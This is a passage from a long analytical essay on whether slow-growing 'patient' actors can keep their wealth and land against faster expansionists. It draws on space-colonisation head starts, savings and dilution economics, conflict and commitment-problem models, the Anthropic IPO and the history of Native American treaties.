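Stone thinks asteroids would be a better source of material than Mercury, and has adapted the model to include refining costs. He expects construction to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take between 20 and 60 years. He estimates that if a company or country started with a $500 million investment, its collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival would have to invest $40 billion to match it if it started four years late, or $75 billion if it started five years late, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment. Stone also models a case in which a small head start leaves the first builder with about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. He doubts that two builders could share the Sun peacefully for long, partly because collectors closer to the Sun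 can shade those farther out.

Some commenters thought his timescales were too long, and others thought they were too short. One asked why the work should take even 20 years. Mercury weighs roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to use it all. That is about 47 doublings, or four years if it doubles every month. Stone agreed that five years was a very cautious figure for turning material into collectors and that days or weeks might be possible, though a shortage of some rare material could slow things down.

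Faster construction makes a head start more valuable. If the number of collectors doubles every five years, an actor who starts a year early has 15% more of them than a rival. If it doubles every year, the early starter has twice as many, and if it doubles every month, about 4,000 times as many.

The same commenter didn't expect such a gap between rivals, because anyone with this technology would know how much they would lose by delaying a year, and waiting would be like the US choosing not to grow for a century. This is reassuring if both rivals want to expand. But a patient actor might well have the technology and wait anyway, and its position gets worse as the others better understand what they would lose by waiting.

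Another commenter thought Stone was far too optimistic about the technology. Small, poorly funded groups are working on separate pieces of it, and the commenter said they are as far from a self-replicating factory in space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. Closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could hide. Stone gave only a 20% chance that someone could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, and even then not for long. Companies' current plans are much smaller. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) examines proposals to run AI on solar power in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and more constant, and quotes Elon Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

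Davidson wasn't sure that the second stage adds much. He suspected that economies could grow so far on Earth that one actor would become dominant before anyone built a swarm. If he is right, a patient actor may have less time than Stone's dates suggest.

### What title doesn't protect

None of this requires anyone to violate a patient actor's property rights. The leader reinvests its profits, chooses its trading partners and guards its discoveries, all of which owners are normally free to do. Stronger property rights could even widen the gap, because patents and trade secrets hinder copying, which is the smaller economy's best chance of keeping up.

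Dividing the frontier in advance would answer Davidson's argument about unclaimed resources, but it would do less to address accelerating growth on Earth. If the leader grew large enough before anyone reached the frontier, it might no longer need to honour the division.

A very large gap in size would also make existing property less secure. When the two economies stand at 60 and 40, the larger would have to spend two-thirds of its output to match everything the smaller one produces. By year 99, it would have to spend only 2%. For a small share of its output, it could then build a larger army than the smaller economy could afford.

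A country with a much larger economy can't always coerce a smaller one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably be far ahead in technology too, which might eventually let it destroy an opponent's weapons before they could be used. On the Forethought podcast, Parrack expected the US to develop space-based means of overcoming nuclear deterrence but refrain from using them.

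So a patient state with nuclear weapons might stay safe for a long time after its share of the world economy became tiny. Most states don't have such weapons, and neither do firms, families or religious communities that want to wait.

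## Whether patient owners can share in the growth of others

A patient actor that can't grow as fast as an expansionist might be able to buy part of one. A community that runs no AI systems can still own shares in companies that do, and its wealth will rise as they grow. In the earlier example of growth at 2% and 5%, the patient actor fell behind because all its wealth was in its own slow business. If it had sold that business and bought shares in its rival's, both actors' wealth would have grown at 5%.

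### Why the most patient saver should win

The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if households differ in how heavily they discount the future, the most patient household, which discounts it least, will end up owning all the capital. Robert Becker proved this in 1980 for a simple model economy in which property is secure and nobody can borrow against future wages.

Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% a year and another at 4%. While savings earn 3%, waiting for more is worthwhile only to the first household, so it saves while the second spends its capital. The first household's savings push the return down until it reaches 2%, which is just enough to keep that household from spending its capital. By then the second household has only its wages. Hayashi explains that if the return never fell, some households' wealth would grow without limit and others' would shrink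 to zero or to subsistence.

Patience here means a willingness to save, which is different from wanting to deliberate. But a community that wants to have resources once it has decided how to use them has a good reason to save until then.

Suppose two owners each start with 50 units and earn 5% a year. The patient one reinvests 90% of its return and the other reinvests half, so their holdings grow at 4.5% and 2.5% a year. After a century the patient owner has 87% of the total, and after two centuries 98%. The next table shows how much this result depends on the rival's spending and on both owners earning the same return.

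| Fraction of its 5% return the rival reinvests | Patient owner's share after a century if it also earns 5% | Its share if it earns only 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 38% | 10% |

A thrifty owner can therefore keep its share with a lower return than its rival's if the rival spends freely. But expansionists may reinvest nearly everything, and no owner can keep reinvesting more than it earns. Against such a rival, a patient owner needs about the same return to keep its share.

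Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which people with no capital keep arriving. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient people permanently keep some of it.

### What full automation would change

Saving has not made the rich own everything so far, partly because extra capital is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to think that accumulating capital had always widened inequality. When the rich saved more, the return on capital fell and wages rose. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that, by most estimates, firms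 can't easily replace workers with machines today.

Full automation would remove this limit, because robots could use the extra hammers. Almost all income would then go to whoever owned the machines. Trammell and Patel measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. They think the income figure could settle at around 0.95, compared with 0.63 for the highest on record in any country.

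It would settle there only if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. That would benefit a patient actor with a reasonable amount of capital, since its share would stop falling. But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn more than others, so wealth would keep concentrating. They predict that the world will end up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to go on doing so.

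The right amount of risk is roughly what the Kelly rule recommends, the amount that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 60% of the time. Someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time typically grows about 2% richer per bet. Someone who stakes half typically grows about 3% poorer, and someone who never bets stays where they are. A patient actor could therefore lose its share through too much caution, even if it saved everything it earned.

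A patient community could also own the wrong assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house is almost useless for building robots or computers. The land under it may not help much either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A community whose wealth is mostly in its homes might have to mortgage them to keep up, and would risk losing them if its investments failed.

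Poor countries face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that once workers are no longer needed, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only a little, because they account for about 5% of world income and foreigners already own many of those in developing countries.

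### Whether the biggest savers would be human

Mowshowitz accepts in *Dos Capital* that these conclusions follow from their premises, but he thinks Trammell and Patel have assumed away the main problem. Their argument depends on property staying secure, and on humans remaining the main owners of capital and continuing to invest sensibly in a world they can barely understand. He sees no good reason to expect any of this.

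His objection is a particular problem for Ramsey's result, because the most patient saver might be an AI. Trammell and Patel consider family trusts and charitable foundations as future owners of great wealth, and Mowshowitz finds it funny that they leave out AIs. An AI has no children to support and may not care whether it gets what it wants now or in a thousand years, so if it could own property, it could reinvest everything.

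Suppose AIs begin with 1% of all capital and reinvest their whole return, while humans reinvest 80% of theirs. If capital earns 5% a year, the AIs will own half of all capital after about 480 years. If it earns 50%, which might be possible in a fully automated economy, they will own half after about 67 years.

Assadi's proposal to give AIs property might make human holdings more secure, but AIs would then be savers that no human could match. If AIs owned nothing and their profits went to shareholders, a patient owner with enough shares could keep up.

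Mowshowitz and Patel disagree about whether falling shares matter. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, and freedom from ageing and death, while other people owned galaxies.

### How a shareholder's fraction shrinks

Buying shares in every listed company does not secure a fixed fraction of the economy, because existing companies issue new shares and new companies appear that the investor doesn't own. If this reduces an owner's fraction by 2% a year, the owner has 36% of its original fraction after 50 years and 13% after a century (0.98^100 is about 0.13). An actor that began with a tenth of all shares would by then have 1.3%, though its holding would be worth 17 times as much as at the start if the total value of all shares grew at 5% a year.

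The 2% figure comes from American history. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, compared the total value of listed American shares with an index of their prices. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices did, so there were about 5.49 shares for every original one, a dilution of 2.3% a year. Someone who owned 1% of the market at the start and never bought more would have had 0.18% at the end.

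Bernstein and Arnott also looked at 16 countries over the twentieth century. In the seven that escaped serious war damage, dividends per share grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. In the nine that war had devastated, the gap was 4.1 points, because rebuilding required a lot of new capital. They suggest that rapid technological change could hurt shareholders in the same way, since an obsolete factory is worth no more than a bombed one. An owner whose stake shrank by 4.1% a year would have only 1.5% of it left after a century.

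Owners can resist dilution by buying new shares. If new shares add 2% to the market's value each year, an owner who receives dividends of 4% can keep its fraction of the market by spending half of those dividends on new shares. This is much easier for a patient actor that saves than for one that lives off its dividends. But it must pay the full market price for each new company, after the founders have made their gains. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) models this by assuming that new firms go to a lucky few and that nobody can sell a claim on a firm before it exists. Everyone else can share in a firm's later growth, but not in the wealth created when it is founded.

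Recent American data look better for shareholders. Eaton Vance calculates that the number of shares in US-listed companies fell by 0.7% a year from 2012 to 2021, because companies bought back more shares than they issued. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* also finds shrinking share counts in the US, Ireland and the Netherlands, but persistent dilution in China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The 2% figure therefore doesn't hold in every country or period. But counts of listed shares can miss a different kind of dilution, because they leave out valuable new companies that stay private.

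### Companies and states that outsiders can't buy

Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel. An investor whose only holdings were the same percentage of every listed company would have seen their share of all corporate capital fall by about an eighth.

Trammell and Patel attribute the change mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software. Outsiders find it hard to value a secret technology, and a company that explained it to them would help its competitors. A large investor can send experts to examine it in private. Extreme inequality could further discourage companies from listing their shares, because they gain little by doing so if a few people own nearly all the money. AI could make secret technologies easier to value, or make it cheaper for small savers to pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt that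 this would close the gap completely.

Large owners can also earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could afford better managers and more kinds of investment. If a large owner earns 6% a year and a small one 5%, the small owner's wealth relative to the large one's halves every 73 years. Equal access to AI advisers might not remove the advantage, since the large owner can buy more advice.

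Some of the fastest growth might come from firms that no one has founded yet. Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that existing owners lose a little to newcomers in each economic generation, and that the newcomers' gains compound. He thinks existing owners have probably kept less than half of the value created in each generation. If they kept half of the total each time, they would have about 3% after five generations. Faster growth would also make each generation shorter.

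Gârleanu and Panageas (2017) provide some support for this in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, finding that self-made businesspeople account for much of the recent rise in wealth inequality. But human founders profit because investors can't own a person's talent. Trammell and Patel point out that existing investors could own an AI founder outright, so they would collect what a human founder would have kept. Newcomers would dilute patient owners' share of wealth much more if AI founders owned themselves.

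*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to an economist's specification, models households that try to protect themselves by buying listed AI shares. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share of it, so they consume 25% less than before. Dividends on listed AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by only a fifth. The AI shares therefore help, but they can't replace everything that goes to the owners of private firms. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, investors also pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they only illustrate the problem.

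States are harder still to buy into. An outsider can lend money to an expansionist government, but a bond pays only the agreed amount, however fast the country grows. Nobody sells shares in an army, a territory or a government's claims in space. Suppose a patient actor owns 10% of every company in an expansionist country, where the government owns 40% of the wealth and companies own the rest. The actor then owns 6% of the country's wealth. If the government's share grows to 70%, the actor's falls to 3%, even if it has bought enough new shares to keep its 10% of every company.

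### What investors in Anthropic earned

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much early access can matter. In March 2025 private investors valued the company, which makes the Claude AI models, at $61.5 billion. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, it was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, summarises TechCrunch's reporting that Notable Capital, Baillie Gifford and GIC, an investment fund owned by Singapore's government, had made about 15 times their money. Dilution probably explains part of the difference between 15 and 24, and some of the three may have bought later at a higher price. Employees did better still, with options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted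 by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

Most savers had to wait for the listing, because index funds and American retirement plans could begin to add the shares only after it (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Trading opened at $111.50. By the end of the next day the price was $88.91, a loss of 20% for anyone who had bought at the open (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The shares later fell below $83 and then reached $123.20, so two weeks of trading are a poor guide to what public investors will eventually earn. But the opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion, so Anthropic would need to be worth $30 trillion for investors who paid that price to make 15 times their money.

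One very successful investment doesn't show that private investments do better on average. Bessemer, another early investor, warned in 2024 that it might lose its whole investment. Most venture capital firms missed out altogether. In *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Terrats (2026) names only four firms with stakes worth more than ten times what they had paid. He adds that 11 of the 15 biggest American listings since 2006 were trading below their initial price a year later, which suggests that waiting for a listing is often a poor way to catch up.

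GIC's gain is the most encouraging example for patient actors. Singapore shared in Anthropic's growth without building a rival or matching its speed, but it needed a large fund that could buy shares privately. A small religious community would have to pool its savings with many others to get the same chance. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could help by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public.

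Even with equal access, some patient actors might not want to buy shares in faster-growing rivals. Of the $93.5 billion that Anthropic's listing raised, $91.6 billion went to the company, so a patient actor that bought shares in the listing to keep up with Anthropic's expansion would also have helped fund it.

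## Whether promises hold when the balance of power is shifting

A patient actor that owns a tenth of a faster-growing company relies on that company to keep paying dividends decades later, when it may be far stronger than its shareholders. Similarly, an actor that holds part of the frontier by treaty relies on the other signatories to honor it. Economists who study conflict don't assume that anyone will keep such promises. In their models, people can produce goods, guard what they have or try to take what others have, and they own whatever they manage to keep.

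Guarding property and taking it from others use up a lot of resources. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) reports that military spending alone took about 2.3% of world output in 2023. By comparison, estimates of the waste caused by trade restrictions, a standard topic in economics courses, typically run from 0.01% to 0.2%.

### How effort becomes a chance of winning

A contest function turns the effort that each side puts into a conflict into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, the chance equals the side's share of total effort, so an actor that spends 100 against a rival's 50 wins two times out of three. A more general version is

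p = a·x^m / (a·x^m + (1 − a)·y^m)

where *p* is the actor's chance of winning, *x* is its effort and *y* is its rival's. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much a lead in effort helps. If neither side has any other advantage, an actor that makes twice the effort wins 67% of the time when *m* is 1 and 94% of the time when *m* is 4. The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures any advantage the actor has at equal effort, such as a mountainous border. When *m* is 1, an owner with *a* at 0.75 has an even chance against an attacker that spends three times as much.

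In some contests, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) explain in *Economics of Conflict*. Suppose a patient actor spends 40 against a rival's 60 and has a 40% chance of winning. If both sides then spend ten times as much, the patient actor's chance stays at 40% when the ratio matters but falls below 2% when the gap matters. So an actor could keep a constant share of a growing economy and still become unable to defend that share.

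Skaperdas and Vaidya apply similar functions to lawsuits and lobbying, where the two sides spend money on persuasion. Suppose a court finds for the rightful owner 80% of the time when both sides spend the same. If decisiveness is 1, a rival that spends four times as much as the owner wins half the time, and one that spends ten times as much wins 71% of the time. This can happen even when the judges are neither corrupt nor biased.

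### Why the poorer side sometimes gains

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its relative position, even though the richer side can afford more weapons and lawyers. In his account, the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its effort into fighting, because it gives up little by neglecting its own production, and most of what it can win comes from what the other side produces.

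In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the contest determines how their combined output is split. In the simplest case, the two outputs add up and decisiveness is 1. If one side has 70 units and the other has 30, each does best to put 25 into fighting. Together they produce 50 units, and each gets 25. The poorer side's share rises from 30% to half, but it would have had 30 units if nobody had needed to fight.

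If the poorer side has only 10 units out of 100, it puts all of them into fighting. How well this works depends on decisiveness.

| Decisiveness | Poorer side's share of joint income | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 21.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 7% | 4.8 |

Hirshleifer's paradox fails if conflict is decisive enough (above about 3 in this example) or if the richer side fights much better. The lecture *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* works through a contest for an outside prize. If both sides fight equally well and the poorer one has resources worth at least a quarter of the prize, each gains a quarter of the prize after subtracting the resources it puts into fighting. If the richer side is three times as effective, it gains 56% and the poorer side 6%.

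This gives patient actors only limited comfort. An expansionist with better AI would probably fight more effectively. The poorer side also gains only by putting great effort into the conflict, which a community that wants quiet to think may be unwilling to do. A patient minority might make that effort in politics, where Hirshleifer thought the paradox helped explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. But he later concluded, in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), that order without a government lasts only if conflict isn't very decisive and everyone has enough income to survive.

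### How a claim becomes property

Grossman (2001), in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, asks how secure a claim is when its owner has to defend it. He argues that a legal system is neither necessary nor sufficient for secure property, and that even in a modern state, locking their doors is probably the most important thing people do to protect their property.

In his model, two identical agents each start with a claim to some resources and divide their time between producing, defending their own claim and challenging the other's. The fraction of a claim that its owner keeps is 1 / (1 + θ·g/h), where *g* is the challenger's effort, *h* is the owner's, and θ measures how effective challenging is compared with defending. Good locks, good courts and a strong norm against theft all make θ smaller. Identical agents end up putting equal effort into defending and challenging, so each keeps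 1 / (1 + θ) of its claim, or two-thirds if θ is 0.5.

Agents waste more effort on conflict when resources matter more to production compared with labour. If the two matter equally and θ is 0.5, each agent spends 31% of its time on conflict. If resources account for 90% of production, as they might when machines do most of the work, that share rises to 80%.

But patient actors grow more slowly than expansionist ones. In the earlier example they grow at 2% and 5% a year, so after a century the expansionist is 18 times as rich. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth on the conflict and θ remains 0.5, the fraction of its claim that the patient actor keeps falls from 67% to 10%. For that fraction to stay at 67%, courts and defences would have to improve enough to halve θ every 24 years.

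Most people don't spend their lives fighting over property, and Grossman offers several explanations. Challenging a claim may have a large fixed cost. Laws or norms may add protection that the owner doesn't have to provide. Owners may deter attacks by building defences before anyone can challenge their claims. Finally, people who deal with each other repeatedly may be able to make credible promises to leave each other alone. A patient actor could benefit from any of these, but a rival's promise is doubtful when the rival expects to become strong enough to end the relationship.

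### Why both sides can want a deal and still fight

Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society* uses a similar model and attributes the waste to a prisoner's dilemma, which arises because people cannot credibly promise not to use force when they would gain from it.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* how the same inability can cause wars even between states that understand each other perfectly. War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve. Even if they see it, they may have a commitment problem, where they can't use the division because one of them will later gain by breaking the agreement.

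Promises are especially hard to rely on when power is shifting. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to invade. His example is German leaders in 1914, who feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but wasn't enough to cause the war by itself.

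Suppose a patient side and an expansionist side are dividing all future income, whose total value we set to 1. Each year's income counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, so this year's is worth 0.1 and everything after it is worth 0.9. The patient side would win a war today with probability 0.6, but that probability falls to 0.1 next year and stays there. War destroys a fifth of all future income, and the winner keeps the rest.

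| What happens | Worth to the patient side |
|---|---|
| It fights now | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| It waits, and the rival dictates terms from next year | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.17 |
| It waits, and gets the best terms the rival would accept next year | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.35 |
| Both sides keep a promise to share equally | 0.50 |

In both cases where the patient side waits, it gets all of this year's income, the most its rival can give it before the balance shifts. From next year, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the remaining income to the patient side, so a rival that dictates terms doesn't have to offer more than that. Fearon sets up the bargaining this way. But the rival could expect only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war next year, so it might concede up to 0.28 to avoid one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this more generous limit.

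Even the generous version is worth less than the 0.48 the patient side would get from a war today, so the patient side does best to attack now. Both sides would prefer an equal split, since the rival would get only 0.32 from that war. But the patient side knows the rival could get more than half next year, so the rival's promise to respect the patient side's title later isn't believable.

### When peace becomes possible again

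Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the amount a rising side can secure by force grows by more than a war would destroy. In the example, the rival can secure 0.32 this year and 0.72 next year, which is worth 0.65 today. The increase from 0.32 to 0.65 is 0.33, which is more than the 0.2 that a war would destroy.

Peace would be possible if the shift were smaller. If the rival dictates terms, the patient side has no reason to attack as long as its chance of winning next year is still at least 0.53. If the patient side can get the best terms, 0.28 is enough. Peace would also be possible if the shift were just as large but slower. If the patient side's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in equal yearly steps, the decline must take at least seven years when the rival dictates terms and at least four when the patient side gets the best ones.

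Caring more about the future makes this harder. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a side that values the future highly may choose war because the gains from winning last a long time. If each year's income counts for 0.99 times the previous year's instead of 0.9, the same shift must take 77 years or 33 years. So an actor that cares about the very long run may have the strongest reason to strike early.

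Peace is also more likely when war would be more destructive. If the rival will dictate terms, war would have to destroy about 80% of everything before the patient side preferred to wait. If the patient side can get the best terms, destroying 29% is enough. Nuclear weapons could easily make a war that destructive.

A binding guarantee would also prevent a war. If the patient side were certain to get 42% of all income from next year onward, it would have no reason to fight, and the rival would end up with 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it gets from a war. An imperfect guarantee can be enough. Suppose a treaty promises the patient side half of all later income, but the rival will dictate terms if the treaty fails. The patient side will wait if it thinks the treaty has at least an 82% chance of holding. Courts, outside guarantors or technical means of binding oneself could provide that confidence,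 provided the rival can't overpower or disable them.

The rising side could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. This gave the others less reason to attack. An expansionist could similarly share weapons, computing power or technology until the patient side's chance of winning later was high enough that it had no reason to attack now. A patient actor should therefore value a transfer of power more than another promise about property.

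Avoiding war doesn't always protect the weaker side, though. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states divide land that is itself a source of military power. If each small concession shifts the odds only slightly, the weaker side never fights. It accepts one demand after another, each just small enough to be better than war. The same could happen on a frontier if its energy and materials made their owner stronger.

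A stable balance can be dangerous too if it is expensive to maintain. Suppose the patient side's chance of winning stays at 0.6 forever and each side owns half of all income. If the patient side has to spend more than 0.02 of total income on deterrence, it keeps less than the 0.48 it would get by fighting once and then disarming. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the US to war or to some form of dictatorship.

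### What this does to the case for waiting

These results weaken the claim that law makes speed unnecessary. In the example, the patient side gets 0.17 if it waits while its rival grows and then dictates terms. If it hurried enough to keep an even chance of winning, it would get at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so it would gain by giving up as much as 29% of all future income to keep up. A patient actor that doesn't trust a later promise therefore has the reasons to race or attack that secure property was supposed to remove.

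Citizens who expect to lose political power could attack early by voting, while their votes still count, to nationalise AI companies, tax them heavily or break them up. The expansionist's property is therefore also at risk, so the expansionist has a reason to seek a guarantee that both sides can trust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

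Dividing the frontier in advance faces the same difficulty. Suppose a treaty gives the patient side 40% of the frontier, and its rival later has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the total. The rival would expect to get 72% by fighting, compared with 60% under the treaty, so it would gain by breaking the treaty. Without outside enforcement, the patient side could keep a share of up to 28%, or the full 40% if war would destroy at least a third of the total. A patient actor without a guarantor can rely on its share only if its rival would expect to do no better by fighting.

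The focal-point argument, in which strong owners spare weak ones to protect a rule they all rely on, assumes many owners who don't know who will be strong later. In the example, there are only two sides, and both know which one is rising. If each side were equally likely to rise, each could expect half of all future income from peace, and neither would want to fight as long as the uncertainty lasted.

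Other owners can also make a promise more believable by punishing anyone who breaks it. In the example, the rival gives up 34% of all later income by keeping a 42% guarantee instead of dictating terms, so losing others' trust would have to cost it more than that to keep it to the promise. A much smaller loss would be enough to protect a small owner. A small owner that could never win a war also poses no threat of an early attack. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous between a few large rivals, such as great powers. Small patient owners may be safer if several strong neighbours still need the same law.

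Modern states can reduce the problem within their borders. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that checks and balances, government by law and the spread of power among many offices let these states make fairly reliable long-term promises about property, which is harder for rulers who govern personally. Such protection could hold between two companies that are both weaker than the state, but it is much less secure when one of them outgrows the state or when the state itself is the expansionist.

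People may also be more restrained than the models predict. In a laboratory experiment, Sheremeta and co-authors let players settle a conflict by a random draw instead of fighting. In theory, players of similar strength should accept the draw and much stronger ones should refuse it and fight, but the option reduced conflict between very unequal players too. This is mildly encouraging, though the stakes were far smaller than control of most of the world's resources.

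## What happened to weaker owners in the past

Between 1778 and 1871 the United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations. Many of these treaties guaranteed the land that a nation kept, and nearly all of those nations then became weaker relative to the settlers. Their history is therefore evidence of how well legal title protects owners who can no longer defend their land. Most of them lost almost all of it. But weaker owners elsewhere have sometimes done much better, and since 1945 large states have seldom annexed entire small ones.

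### Why settlers bought land before they took it

The early United States had little money and almost no standing army, and feared that Native nations would ally with its European rivals. Carlos, Feir and Redish write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Two years later, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war over a few intruders' settlements on Native land would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and that he preferred to send troops against the intruders.

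*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains the shift from treaties to war by comparing the cost of fighting with the cost of bargaining. At first, settlers who wanted Native American land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. The US then raised a standing army for its war with Mexico, and settlers could lobby Washington to fight for them at other people's expense. Battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades.

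Suppose a valley is worth 100 to the settlers and 40 to the tribe that lives there. The settlers have an 80% chance of winning a war, which would cost them 50. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30 to them, so they would rather buy the valley at any price below 70, which leaves room to pay the tribe more than 40. If taxpayers elsewhere cover 45 of the 50, fighting is worth 75 to the settlers and they will pay at most 25. The settlers will then go to war if the tribe won't sell for less than the valley is worth to it.

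The low cost of using force also affected the deals that people did sign. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid. Carlos and colleagues found that even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to give up land within the decade. They also cite an analysis of the wording of nearly 600 treaties, statutes and orders, which shows the terms getting harsher over the century. If Native title had been secure, more demand should have meant better terms for the sellers.

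Some nations didn't get even the harsh terms they had agreed to. In treaties made in 1851, more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties because the reservations included gold-bearing land, and one of them said the whole army couldn't keep miners out once digging there was profitable. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation.

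The model of raiding and trading convincingly explains why the early republic held back from raiding. The count of treaties is weaker evidence that the early sales were voluntary, because it includes the treaty the government used to remove the Cherokee.

### The Cherokee win in court and lose their land

Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. Assadi told Filan that they might have needed only a tenth of their land, and that Jefferson had in mind a partly coerced sale of the rest. The Cherokee largely did what Jefferson asked. They ran productive farms, some with slaves, and set up a government modelled on the American one.

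Cherokee land was valuable, and it became more so when prospectors found gold on it. Georgia passed laws to take over the territory and gave plots to its own citizens by lottery. When the Cherokee sued, the Supreme Court ruled in 1831 that they were a "domestic dependent nation", so they couldn't bring the case as a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who supported removing the Cherokee, did nothing to stop it.

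In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota with the United States, which exchanged the tribe's homeland for land in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 the army marched some 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

The Cherokee had treaties, access to the courts and a favourable ruling, but they had no votes in Georgia and nobody was willing to enforce the ruling against the state. Assadi regards removal as a harmful mistake that came from racism and weak policing, because it showed other tribes that American promises were worthless and made later wars worse. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president. The later wars were expensive, but they didn't stop the government from getting the land.

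Removal is also some evidence against the argument that robbing one group frightens all other owners. Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger while Native ones weakened. They quote Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1840 that no other country had a keener love of property than the United States. Settlers evidently didn't expect to lose their own land next. They had some reason not to, because the Cherokee held their land as a nation, under treaties, while a settler in Georgia held an ordinary deed. This difference makes Hanson's advice that weak and strong owners should use the same law look sensible, and events in Michigan also support it.

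Officials in Michigan were urging Native communities to move west by 1838, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales, as settlers did, with money saved from treaty payments. But Carlos and colleagues think the main reason they could stay was probably that fewer people wanted land in Michigan than in Georgia.

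### Title that anyone could buy

Ordinary deeds did not protect everyone who received them. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government break up reservations that tribes owned in common. A family typically received 160 acres. The government held this land in trust for 25 years, after which the family could sell it. Officials declared the remaining land surplus and opened much of it to settlers.

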